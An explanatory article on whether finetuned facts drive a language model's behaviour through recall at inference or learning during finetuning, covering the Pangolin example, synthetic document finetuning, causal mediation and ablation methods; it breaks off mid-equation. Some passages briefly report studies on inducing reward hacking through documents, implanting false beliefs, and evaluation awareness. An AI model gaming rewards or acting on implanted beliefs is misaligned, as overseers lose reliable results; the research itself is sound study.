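# Ablating and patching finetuned facts to test what drives a language model's behaviour

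## Two explanations of behaviour learned from stated facts

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing and then usually finetune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller, more selective set of texts. In most finetuning, the developer collects examples of the kind of reply they want and trains the model to produce similar ones. But finetuning on text that only states a fact can also change behaviour. Suppose a developer finetunes a model on a few hundred sentences saying that a chatbot named Pangolin answers in German, none of which contains a German reply. Someone later gives the model a question in English, asks for Pangolin's answer, and gets one in German.

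Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) devised the Pangolin example in *Taken out of context* to study what they call out-of-context reasoning, the use of facts from training that appear nowhere in the prompt. There are two possible explanations when a model prompted as Pangolin answers in German. The first is recall at inference, the stage at which a trained model answers prompts. On this explanation, the model may retrieve the stated fact each time it is prompted as Pangolin and act on it. The second is learning during finetuning, in which the training itself may have tied the name Pangolin to German output, so that the model has nothing to retrieve when the question arrives.

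The difference matters in practice because, if the behaviour depends on recalling the fact, finding that fact inside the model and blocking it stops the behaviour. If training has already built the behaviour into the model, the model still answers in German after the fact is blocked, even though it can no longer state what language Pangolin speaks.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words). For each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feedforward block (often called an MLP), which works on one position at a time. Each block adds its output to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream.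 After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

In the Pangolin prompt, the name appears early and the reply begins at the end. If the fact affects the reply, the model has to carry it from the name's position to the end. For example, a feedforward block might add "answers in German" to the residual stream at the name's position, and attention in a later layer might bring it to the position where the reply starts.

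Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Activations are the vectors it computes while processing a prompt. Finetuning changes the weights. Ablation removes all or part of an activation during a run and leaves the weights unchanged, so it can affect the model's use of a learned fact only if the activations represent that fact.

Finetuning can adjust every weight in the model, but this takes a lot of compute, so many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, so that for an input *x* the block outputs *Wx* + *BAx*, up to a scaling constant. The rank is the number of dimensions the added term passes through, commonly 64 in the work described here, compared with thousands for *W*. LoRA also makes the effect of finetuning easier to study, because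 researchers can separately compute *BAx*, which is exactly what finetuning contributed at that block for that input.

### Stating a behaviour and showing it

A demonstration is a training example that shows the behaviour, such as an English question with a German answer. Declarative text states the fact or rule without showing the behaviour. An induced behaviour occurs when a model trained on declarative text starts to act accordingly, beyond just repeating the text.

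Behaviour learned from stated facts proved hard to induce. Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with its own task, such as answering in German (Pangolin), giving a country's international calling code, or replying with the antonym of an adjective. They first finetuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on one description per chatbot, repeated 300 times. Averaged over the seven tasks, the model performed the described task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before finetuning, a difference they attributed to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the repetitions with 300 different phrasings ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), accuracy rose to 17%. Adding demonstrations for three chatbots outside the seven raised it further.

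The German task was one of the hard ones. In a breakdown by task for models trained with those extra demonstrations, GPT-3 scored zero on it, and the average came largely from easier tasks such as repeating a fixed phrase. Yet in a more difficult version, where the prompt named only the company that makes Pangolin, GPT-3 models answered in German on most test inputs with one particular wording of the prompt.

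In the same experiments, even the smallest models learned to answer unfamiliarly worded questions about what each chatbot does, but they improved much less at acting on the descriptions. Being able to recite a fact is evidently not enough to produce the behaviour.

Researchers have since automated the paraphrasing on a large scale. Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on thousands of generated documents that all presuppose a chosen proposition. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline. It starts with a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the proposition holds. A language model then proposes types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers) and ideas for documents of each type, writes the documents, and finally criticises and revises them. For Pangolin this might yield a product review, a support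 manual and a news story about a confused customer, all taking the German for granted.

The researchers put a short tag at the start of every synthetic document, exclude the tag from the training loss, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without those steps, the model tends to bring up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions. They then train the model on next-token prediction with LoRA. Their standard run used 40,000 of each kind of document on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. A model trained on documents that gave 450°F as the usual baking temperature for cakes used that figure when asked to write code for a smart oven, even though the documents had a very different format. Variety among the documents was a main reason the model applied the fact in such different contexts.

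*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a larger version of the recipe specifically to induce a behaviour. It starts from 11 key facts, with 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type. Each of the resulting 33,000 ideas yields between one and ten documents.

### The medical-advice experiment

The question of mechanism comes from *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023). The paper tested whether stated facts still affect a model's behaviour when they conflict with demonstrations.

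In their main experiment, the researchers finetuned all the parameters of Llama-2 7B Chat. The demonstrations were short exchanges in which a user had a problem with either a household object or a part of the body. The assistant gave advice about objects, such as a broken chair, starting with "Sure", and refused to help with body parts, such as an infected ear, starting with "Sorry". In each run, the researchers left four body parts and four objects out of the demonstrations, chosen at random from 16 of each. They wrote declarative text about these held-back items in 200 phrasings. They used this text to tell chatbots to answer questions about two of the body parts and two of the objects, and to refuse questions about the other four items.

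A model trained on the demonstrations alone extended the pattern to the held-back items with 95% accuracy. It gave "Sure" a median probability of 89% for objects and 1% for body parts. So for a held-back item such as a toe, the demonstrations point to refusal, while the declarative text may point to advice.

To measure the pull of the text, Meinke and Evans defined the direction-adjusted effect. For an item *x*, a model *M* trained on demonstrations plus descriptions, and a model *D* trained on demonstrations only, it is

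$$
\mathrm{DAE}_x = s_x\left(\log\frac{p_M(\text{advice}\mid x)}{p_M(\text{refusal}\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_D(\text{advice}\mid x)}{p_D(\text{refusal}\mid x)}\right)
$$

Each fraction gives the odds of advice over refusal, which the researchers approximated by comparing the "Sure" and "Sorry" tokens. The bracket is therefore the change in log-odds that the descriptions caused. The factor *s* is +1 where the text favoured advice and −1 where it favoured refusal, so a positive value always means the model moved in the direction the text favoured. Because each run steered half the items towards advice and half towards refusal, a model that had become more agreeable about everything would average zero.

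Over 20 runs the mean effect was 0.58 nats (units of natural logarithm), with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.36. Meinke and Evans translate this as a rise in the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 3%, but that overstates it. An increase of 0.58 nats raises 1% to about 1.8%, and reaching 3% would take about 1.1 nats. At either probability, the model still almost always refuses. Adding true descriptions of the items in the demonstrations might have taught the model to take descriptions into account, but it did not strengthen the effect (0.42 ± 0.36 nats).

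An obvious worry is that nothing deserving the name of inference has happened. If a word keeps turning up near "female" in training, the model may become likelier to produce "female" after that word, whatever the sentences mean. Meinke and Evans ran controls for this, though on a different task. There the demonstrations were profiles of teachers, 80% male for European countries and 20% male for African ones (or the reverse), and the declarative text stated that nearly all teachers in some held-back country were women, or men. On Llama-2 7B the basic effect was 1.46 nats. They then varied the overlap in wording:

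- When the text named only a country's large cities and the prompt named the country, the effect was 0.45 nats.
- When the prompt named the capital and the text had named the country, it was 0.35.
- With "man" and "woman" in place of "male" and "female" in the text, it was 1.06.
- When the profile gave the teacher's name before the gender, so that the model had to commit itself through its choice of name, it was 0.87.

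The effect shrinks but does not disappear. Some of the reduction may come from removing word associations, and some may be reasonable caution, since facts about teachers in Milan do not establish anything about teachers in Italy as a whole. Keyword matching cannot explain the remaining effect. Nobody ran equivalent controls on the medical task, so applying the same conclusion there is an extrapolation.

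These results are from 2023, on models now several generations old, and the small size of the effects is a poor guide to current systems. The general finding has held up, with exceptions. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report that training on documents that discuss reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) but don't demonstrate it can raise or lower how often a model does it. The nearest successor to the medical experiment is in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), where Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents about the principles the models were supposed to follow, and then on demonstrations. Two models trained on identical demonstrations could end up with different values, depending on the documents.

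However, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The training was meant to stop later reward hacking from spreading into wider misconduct, but it failed. How the successful cases work is also unsettled, and *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* says it is still unclear when and how models generalise from new training data.

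### Why behaviour does not settle it

Meinke and Evans named two possible mechanisms but tested neither. The model might reason at inference, retrieving memorised facts and using them without writing them down. Or it might reason during finetuning, deriving conclusions that it can use later. They guessed that the simplest possibility is for statements to get "memorized and recalled at an intermediate layer."

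The talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* describes the same two explanations using chained facts. Suppose separate documents state that the company Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German, and the prompt mentions only Latent AI. The model could retrieve the two facts one after the other while processing the prompt, or it could have combined them during training, leaving a single step. The speaker thinks a model is very unlikely to be able to retrieve a hundred premises in sequence, and accepts that the two mechanisms may work together.

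A conclusion stored during training might itself be a kind of fact ("Latent AI's assistant answers in German") that the model must still look up, or it might be only a changed tendency. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a change can be simple. In most of the tasks examined, what LoRA added to the model pointed in almost the same direction whatever the text. Those models were trained on examples, with no stated facts, so the finding does not carry over directly to Pangolin, but it does make learning during finetuning a plausible explanation.

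The Pangolin model's answers alone don't show which explanation is right. Both predict that it will reply in German when prompted as Pangolin. The model also answers "German" when asked what language Pangolin uses, but this only shows that it can retrieve the fact to answer that question, not that it does so while replying to a question about the weather. The two-document version looks more promising as a test because neither "Pangolin" nor "German" occurs in the prompt, but training may have already joined the two facts.

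Failures are just as ambiguous. The small models that could recite the descriptions but not act on them may have failed to retrieve the fact in the setting where it mattered, or finetuning may have taught them the sentence without changing their behaviour. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) gives some support to the first explanation. Its experiments train models on unchanged sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y", but alter the models' internal state during training. Afterwards the models are much better at producing the facts for kinds of request they used to miss. In one comparison, accuracy reached 0.94, against 0.72 when 5% of the facts had appeared in the form of the requests. A model can evidently store a fact that it fails to retrieve for some requests, so a missing behaviour doesn't necessarily mean the model hasn't learned the fact.

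Cleverer questions do only a little to separate the two explanations. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested the Pangolin example in reverse. They finetuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, put German replies into the conversation as though the model had written them, and asked it its name. It answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, up from 49% without the replies. The other two chatbots gave no such result, nor did the smaller GPT-4o mini. The researchers suggest that the model either makes a hidden chain of inference from the German to the description to the name, or relies on a simple association in which description and name lie close together inside the model. They propose testing this with questions such as which chatbot would *not* have written these replies, which only a chain of inference should be able to answer. But a correct answer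 would show only that the model can reason from the fact when a question requires it. An ordinary request for Pangolin's reply doesn't require it, so association alone might produce the German reply.

The cause of a behaviour can also change during training. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B models further with reinforcement learning, giving a small reward for cheerful film reviews and a far larger one for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. Models without the Pangolin descriptions never learned to write in German for the larger reward, while models with them wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the descriptions were crucial to learning this behaviour and that the model did not use them afterwards. Their evidence for the second claim is that the model also replied in German under other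 chatbots' names, but this is weak because the effect was at least an order of magnitude smaller than for Pangolin. It is still plausible that a behaviour which began with a recalled fact would stop needing it once training had rewarded the behaviour often enough, and someone who saw only the finished model could not tell that this had happened.

### What removing the fact should do

The two explanations disagree about what happens if the fact is absent from the activations while the model replies. Recall at inference makes the fact's representation, meaning the activations that carry its content, a link in the chain from prompt to German (a mediator, in the vocabulary of causal analysis). Learning during finetuning does not. Suppose a researcher could delete that representation cleanly during a run and touch nothing else:

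| Prompt, with the fact's representation deleted | Recall at inference predicts | Learning during finetuning predicts |
|---|---|---|
| "What language does Pangolin answer in?" | The model cannot say | The model cannot say |
| An English question, to answer as Pangolin | A reply in English | A reply in German |
| An English question, with an instruction to reply in German | A reply in German | A reply in German |

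Only the middle row separates the two explanations, but it is hard to interpret without the other two rows. The top row checks that the deletion worked. If the model can still name Pangolin's language, the fact is still there in some form, and German replies in the middle row don't favour either explanation. The bottom row checks that the deletion was not too broad. If a researcher wiped out everything to do with German, the model would reply in English as Pangolin under either explanation, because it could no longer write German. If both mechanisms contribute, German replies in the middle row would drop only partially.

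Meinke and Evans guess that the model recalls the statement in an intermediate layer. If so, deleting the statement in the earliest layers should do nothing, because the model has not yet recalled it, and deleting it near the top should do little, because the model has already used it. Deletion should disrupt the German replies only in a band of layers in between. This band should matter more when facts are chained, because a model that first identifies Pangolin halfway up has only the remaining layers in which to recall that Pangolin replies in German.

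## What it means for behaviour to run through a fact's representation

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) set out the definitions that researchers now apply to neural networks. In one of his examples, a drug gives some patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it also affects the disease. A trial that compares treated with untreated patients measures the drug's total effect on the disease, including the part that comes through the aspirin.

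Pearl would isolate the direct effect by giving a patient the drug but holding their aspirin dose at what they would have taken without the drug. He would isolate the indirect effect by withholding the drug and giving the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. This is rarely possible with people, because it requires observing the same patient both treated and untreated.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that a researcher can easily run the same sentence through a language model under any intervention. The study treated the model's components as mediators and tested for gender bias, with a word in the prompt as the cause. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When the researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to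 13.1. To find how much of that change passed through a particular neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it had taken for "man".

Researchers have since used many kinds of component as mediators, from single neurons to whole layers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys them. In one of its examples, which resembles the question about Pangolin, a model's refusal of a request might run through an internal representation of toxicity or through something superficial, such as the mention of a demographic group. The refusal looks the same either way, but the model will treat new requests differently depending on which one it runs through.

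### Finetuning as the cause

Vig and colleagues kept the weights fixed and changed the prompt. For a finetuned fact, the cause is instead the change from the base model's weights, *W*₀, to the finetuned model's weights, *W*₁, while each English question put to Pangolin stays the same. The mediator *M* is the fact's representation, and the outcome *Y* is the probability of a German reply, averaged over many questions.

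*Y*(*W*, *M*(*W*′)) stands for the outcome when a model with weights *W* processes the prompt while *M* has the value it takes in a model with weights *W*′. When *W* and *W*′ differ, the researcher has to create the combination. They run one model on the prompt, save the activations that make up *M*, then run the other model on the same prompt and overwrite its activations with the saved ones. The effects are

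$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= Y(W_1,M(W_1))-Y(W_0,M(W_0))\\
\text{direct} &= Y(W_1,M(W_0))-Y(W_0,M(W_0))\\
\text{indirect, in the finetuned model} &= Y(W_1,M(W_1))-Y(W_1,M(W_0))\\
\text{indirect, in the base model} &= Y(W_0,M(W_1))-Y(W_0,M(W_0))
\end{aligned}
$$

There are two indirect effects because a researcher can change *M* while the rest of the model is finetuned, or while the rest of it is still the base model. Here is an example with invented numbers, where each cell gives the probability of a German reply:

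| | *M* from the base model | *M* from the finetuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Finetuned weights | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Finetuning raises the probability from 0.04 to 0.80, so the total effect is 0.76. The direct effect is the increase that remains when *M* is held at its value from before finetuning, which is 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56. The indirect effect is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 in the finetuned model, but only 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 in the base model.

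The direct effect and the finetuned model's indirect effect always add up to the total (0.56 + 0.20 = 0.76), because the 0.60 is added in one and subtracted in the other. Using the base model's indirect effect instead gives a sum of only 0.62. Pearl shows that this second sum also equals the total in a linear model, but a transformer is not linear.

Papers use the names of these effects differently. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" corresponds to the 0.06. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses that name for the 0.20 and calls the 0.06 the "pure" indirect effect. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined a "pure direct effect" in 1992, and Pearl later adopted the definition but changed the name to "natural". So anyone reading that a component has a large natural indirect effect needs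 to check which model or prompt the researchers started from.

### Why the two indirect effects differ

The gap between 0.20 and 0.06 is an interaction, meaning that the effect of *M* depends on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues write it as a combination of all four outcomes, which in this example is 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.14.

One possible reason is that finetuning changed the layers that use the fact as well as the layers that retrieve it. If later layers had to learn to turn "Pangolin answers in German" into German text, the base model can't do much with the fact when a researcher supplies it. Pearl describes a similar case, in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works only when aspirin is present. If aspirin alone does nothing for this patient, then the direct effect of the drug is zero, and so is the effect of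 giving aspirin without the drug. The patient still recovers when treated, entirely because of the interaction between the two.

The scale of measurement can also produce a gap between the two indirect effects, and in the invented example it explains the entire gap. Patching the finetuned state into the base model moves the odds of a German reply from 1:24 to 1:9. Restoring the same state in the finetuned model moves them from 3:2 to 4:1. Each change multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In log-odds, the scale Meinke and Evans used for their medical-advice experiment, both indirect effects are 0.98 nats and there is no interaction. The gap appears in probabilities because the same increase in log-odds raises a probability much more from 60% than from 4%. If the patched base model had reached only 5%, its odds would have risen by a factor of about 1.3, and the two indirect effects would differ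 on both scales. That would be some evidence that the finetuned layers make better use of the fact.

In practice, the interaction can be negligible or very large. When Vig and colleagues swapped "she" for "he" in their prompts, the direct and indirect effects of individual attention heads (the separate units inside an attention block) added up to roughly the total effect, so there was almost no interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each version of the indirect effect. On a grammar task where the two prompts differed in one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. On a task about completing a year, where the prompts differed more, it fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove that the interaction is small when changing the prompt barely changes the mediator or barely changes everything else.

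That guarantee doesn't hold for finetuning, because the later layers have also changed. Even if both models responded linearly to *M*, the finetuned one might respond five times as strongly. Researchers who study a finetuned fact should therefore measure both indirect effects, preferably in log-odds as well as probabilities.

### Necessary, sufficient, or partly responsible

One indirect effect comes from removing the fact from the finetuned model, which tests whether the fact's representation is necessary for the behaviour, and the other comes from patching that representation into the base model, which tests whether it is sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses two imaginary circuits to explain why neither result implies the other.

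Suppose a German reply requires both the fact and a finetuned layer that acts on it. Ablating the fact stops the German, but patching it into the base model has no effect, because the base model lacks the finetuned layer. A researcher who only patched would therefore miss the fact's role. Now suppose the finetuned model holds two copies of the fact, and either is enough to produce German. Patching one copy into the base model produces German, but ablating one copy in the finetuned model changes nothing, so a researcher who only ablated would miss the fact's role.

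Sufficiency also becomes easier to show, but less informative, towards the end of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a late activation already reflects everything the earlier layers computed. Near the last layer, the activation may just contain the decision to write German. Patching it into the base model will then produce German whether or not the decision came from a recalled fact. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem in *Weight Patching*. They run a base model and a finetuned model on the same input and copy activations from the finetuned model to the base model, one component at a time. They warn that a component that looks important in this test may only be collecting or amplifying signals from earlier in the network.

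Ablation sets *M* to a value the researcher chooses, such as zero or its average over many texts, rather than to the base model's version. Pearl calls the effect of a cause "controlled" when the mediator is held at a chosen value, and "natural" when the mediator takes the value it would have had without the cause. He also shows that only direct effects have a controlled version. The fall in German replies after zeroing *M* is therefore not strictly an indirect effect of finetuning. It is close to one if zero acts like the base model's state, meaning it contains nothing about Pangolin and disturbs nothing else.

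Mediation is full when the direct effect is zero. In the example, giving the finetuned model the base model's *M* would have to bring German replies back down to 4%. If they stayed at 80%, there would be no mediation through *M*. The invented result of 60% is partial mediation. The percentage mediated depends on the model and the scale. The indirect effect is 26% of the total in the finetuned model and 8% in the base model, but in log-odds it is 21% in both. The percentage can also stop making sense when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, because one of them can then be larger than the total. Pearl mentions a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which encourage thrombosis.

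The same change in an average can also have different explanations. A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 might mean that every German reply became somewhat less likely, or that the model recalls the fact for a quarter of the questions it answers in German and doesn't need it for the rest. Measuring the change for each question would distinguish these cases.

### When the behaviour survives

Suppose a researcher deletes *M* and the finetuned model still replies in German as Pangolin. To conclude that the model does not recall the fact in order to reply, the researcher needs three premises:

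1. The deleted state carried the fact.
2. The deletion removed it completely.
3. No other route supplied the fact.

If all three premises hold, the model had no access to the fact while replying, so recall can't have produced the German. The argument is valid, but each premise is hard to establish.

If the deleted state did not carry the fact, deleting it shows nothing about whether the behaviour depends on that fact. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an extreme case, a direction in activation space that reliably distinguishes two prompts but has no influence on any later component. A researcher searching for activations that differ between Pangolin prompts and others could find such a direction, delete it and see the model still respond in German. The researcher can check for this by asking the model which language Pangolin uses. If it can still answer, the deletion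 missed the fact or removed too little of it.

Passing this check is not quite enough, though, because the model might retrieve the fact in one place when asked about Pangolin and in another when asked to reply as Pangolin. The deletion may then have blocked only the retrieval that answers the direct question.

If the deletion was incomplete, what remains of the fact may be enough to produce the behaviour. Projecting out one direction, for example, leaves anything the model stores along other directions. The way researchers measure the outcome can also hide the deletion's effect. If a model always writes its most likely next word, and the probability of starting in German falls from 95% to 60%, it will still start in German every time. Counting German replies would miss this substantial effect, so researchers need to compare the probabilities to see it.

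The fact may also have reached the reply by another route, such as a second position in the prompt or a later layer that retrieved it again after the deletion. Testing small pieces one at a time can miss most of an effect. Vig and colleagues found that the indirect effects of changing neurons separately in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together gave an indirect effect of 112.3.

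Once the model has written a few German words, it will tend to continue in German, since text that starts in German usually stays German. If a researcher deletes the fact only after the reply has begun, the German will continue under either explanation. The researcher therefore has to delete the fact before the model writes its first word, and that word is the cleanest place to measure the effect.

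The direct effect of 0.56 in the example is the part of the effect that does not pass through *M*. If *M* covers one copy of the fact and the model reads another, recall of the second copy counts as part of the direct effect. The 0.56 is therefore evidence that the model learned to write German during finetuning, rather than recalling the fact, only to the extent that *M* includes every copy the model could have used. Even then, it applies only to the German that survived the intervention, and it does not show whether finetuning taught the model a narrow link between Pangolin and German or a general tendency to write more German.

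### When the behaviour disappears

Now suppose the German stops. The researcher would like to conclude that the model was recalling the fact. This argument still requires the deleted state to have carried the fact, and it adds a fourth premise:

4. The deletion damaged nothing else that the behaviour needs.

If the German stopped, it matters less whether the deletion was complete and whether there were other routes, because whatever remained of the fact, in *M* or elsewhere, was not enough to sustain the German. But if the German only becomes less frequent, both premises matter again, because an incomplete deletion or a second copy will usually make the fact look less important than it is.

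An explicit instruction to reply in German, as in the earlier table, would reveal damage to the model's German, but damage can be less specific. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats Neel Nanda's example of two neurons whose joint activity always lies on a circle. Setting each neuron to its average puts the pair at the centre, a combination the model never produces. Later layers may respond to it unpredictably, and the model could stop replying in German for that reason. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer replacing activations with those from another run, partly because this tends to keep the model closer to its normal states.

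Using the base model's state is an example of this, but it may remove more than the fact. Finetuning may also have changed the same activations in other ways, for instance by adding a signal that the prompt concerns a chatbot, and the base model's activations lack all of these changes. If the model stops responding in German after the replacement, the cause could be the missing fact or any of the other missing changes.

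The requirement that the deleted state carried the fact is also easier to violate than it looks. Suppose training tied the name Pangolin directly to German output, so the model responds in German without recalling the fact. The model still has to recognise the name. If *M* includes the activations that identify Pangolin, deleting it stops the German and also leaves the model unable to say what language Pangolin uses. We would expect both results if the German depended on recalling the fact, but here they come from deleting the name. A researcher can catch this by training the model on a second fact, such as that Latent AI makes Pangolin, and asking about it after the deletion. A model that has lost only the fact about German should still be able to say who makes Pangolin.

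### Can an intervention show what caused the behaviour?

Mueller raises a more general objection, which applies even when every intervention is technically perfect. Nearly all these experiments rely on a counterfactual theory of causation, in which A causes B if B would not have happened without A. Philosophers have known for decades that this test gives wrong answers in some situations, and Mueller argues that such situations are common in neural networks.

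In his main example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if one of them hadn't thrown, so according to the test neither rock was a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If two copies of the Pangolin fact both feed into the reply, the model still replies in German when either one is deleted, and a researcher who tested them in turn would conclude that the model recalls nothing. A variant, preemption, occurs when the second cause acts only if the first is missing, like a backup component that becomes active after an ablation.

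The second problem is that causal dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the boulder didn't keep the hiker alive. Similarly, showing that finetuning changed *M* and that ablating *M* stops the German doesn't establish that finetuning produced the German through *M*. Finetuning may have changed *M* only trivially, so that the base model's version would have worked just as well.

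Mediation analysis addresses this second problem by replacing *M* with *M*(*W*₀), its state in the base model. This tests both links at once because it undoes only the change that finetuning made to *M*. If the behaviour stays the same, the indirect effect is zero, even if setting *M* to zero would have severely disrupted the behaviour.

Overdetermination is harder to answer. One reply is that two copies of a fact would normally each add something to the probability of German, so deleting either should cause at least a small drop. Mueller accepts that causes in networks usually add up in this way, and in 2024 he knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But he points out that extra input can have almost no effect once a component is close to its maximum, and that researchers often discard effects below some threshold. They could therefore easily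 dismiss a small drop as noise.

He recommends inserting the fact as well as deleting it. A copy of the fact that seems unimportant when a researcher removes it may produce the behaviour when they add it to a run that lacks it. For Pangolin, the base model may be the wrong place to try this, since it may lack the layers that act on the fact. Patching the state into the finetuned model while it is replying as another chatbot would be more informative. If the model then switches to German, the state can drive the behaviour, although this doesn't prove that it normally does.

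The other remedy is to delete several candidates together. There are too many combinations to test them all, so Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. Deleting more components does not always have a larger effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Ablating all 144 attention heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by 3.68 logits, less than ablating only the 26 heads known to perform the task.

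Mueller also considers replacing the counterfactual theory, for instance with one that traces the transfer of some conserved quantity from cause to effect. He concludes that counterfactual tests remain the most practical choice, since researchers can control every part of a network. His paper mainly covers searches for individual components, and he leaves open how far the problems extend to methods that erase a concept from a whole layer.

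The possibility of a second copy of the finetuned fact hardly matters if German disappears after a clean deletion. It matters much more if German survives, because the researcher then has to rule out a second copy and can't do so by deleting one state at a time. Replacing the entire residual stream at some layer, at every position, with the base model's would remove every copy of the fact that the finetuned model had retrieved by that layer. But it would also remove everything else that finetuning had contributed up to that point, and the later layers, which still have their finetuned weights, could retrieve the fact again.

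## Which internal state counts as the fact

A researcher who wants to delete the Pangolin fact first has to decide which activations carry it. Training on documents about Pangolin changes several things in a model, and at least four of them could be called "the fact". They usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but deleting each one has a different effect.

### Four candidates

The *content* is the information that links Pangolin to German. It is the part of the model's internal state that would have differed if the documents had said that Pangolin answers in French. Only activations that carry this content count as the fact's representation.

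A *truth signal* marks a statement as true, whatever its subject. A model can represent the claim that Pangolin answers in German and still treat it as false, just as a reader can understand a sentence and think it wrong. The claim's content would then be present without the truth signal.

A *topic trace* is a constant bias towards the subject and style of the finetuning documents. Finetuning on thousands of texts about one chatbot may leave a model slightly biased towards chatbots, product reviews and perhaps German, even when the prompt is about gardening.

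The last candidate is the model's *readiness to state* the fact when someone asks. A model can also have the content without this readiness. For example, a model playing a guessing game needs the secret word to give good hints, but it mustn't say the word.

Suppose the Pangolin model really does recall the fact each time it replies. A researcher who doesn't know this deletes one of the four states and then tests the model:

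| State deleted | "What language does Pangolin answer in?" | An English question, to answer as Pangolin | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The model cannot say | A reply in English | Recall at inference (correct) |
| Truth signal | "German", perhaps with doubts | German or English | Unclear |
| Topic trace | "German" | A reply in German | The deletion missed the fact |
| Readiness to state | The model cannot say | A reply in German | Learning during finetuning (wrong) |

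The last row is the most dangerous case. The deletion passes the usual check, because the model no longer names the language when asked, but the content remains and can still produce the German. A question that requires the fact without asking for it would expose the mistake. For example, if the model still recommends Pangolin to a customer who reads only German, the content has survived.

Deleting the topic trace can also mislead in the opposite direction. Every document mentions German, so the trace may include a general bias towards German. Deleting it could then stop a model from replying in German even if the model never recalls the fact.

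The effect of deleting the truth signal is harder to predict, because a model can act on a claim without treating it as true. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false fact was true, its answers to open questions were consistent with the fact, but it did badly when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. So without the truth signal, the Pangolin model would still recall the fact and might keep replying in German. The model presumably uses the same signal for every other statement, so deleting it would disturb much more than the Pangolin fact.

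### How researchers find a direction

Researchers usually look for such states as directions in activation space. A direction is a vector *v*, and its dot product with an activation *h* measures how much of that direction the activation contains. There are three common ways to find a candidate direction.

One is to compare the finetuned model with the base model. The researcher runs both on the same *n* texts, records the activations at one layer and position, and averages the differences:

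$$
\bar\delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_{\text{finetuned}}(x_i)-h_{\text{base}}(x_i)\right)
$$

The average depends heavily on which texts are used. On prompts that mention Pangolin, it contains everything that finetuning added there, including the content of the fact if the model retrieves it. On texts about gardening, it should not contain a fact that the model retrieves only when the name appears. It contains only what finetuning added everywhere, which is close to the definition of a topic trace.

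Another way is to compare prompts within the finetuned model that differ only in the chatbot's name. Averaging the internal states for each name over many prompts, then subtracting one average from the other, cancels the effect of the shared wording. But if the other name did not appear in the model's training data, the difference will include familiarity with Pangolin and everything else in the documents about it. It is better to compare Pangolin with a chatbot whose documents look the same except that it answers in French. The topic and style then largely cancel too, leaving the name and the language. Averaging over several German-speaking and several French-speaking chatbots mostly removes the effect of the names.

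Even this direction may represent only the decision about which language to write in, rather than the content of the fact. So it helps to collect the activations on prompts that mention the chatbots but don't ask for a reply from them.

The third way is to train a linear probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as its input. The researcher labels each example (German-speaking or French-speaking, say, or true or false) and fits a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that

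$$
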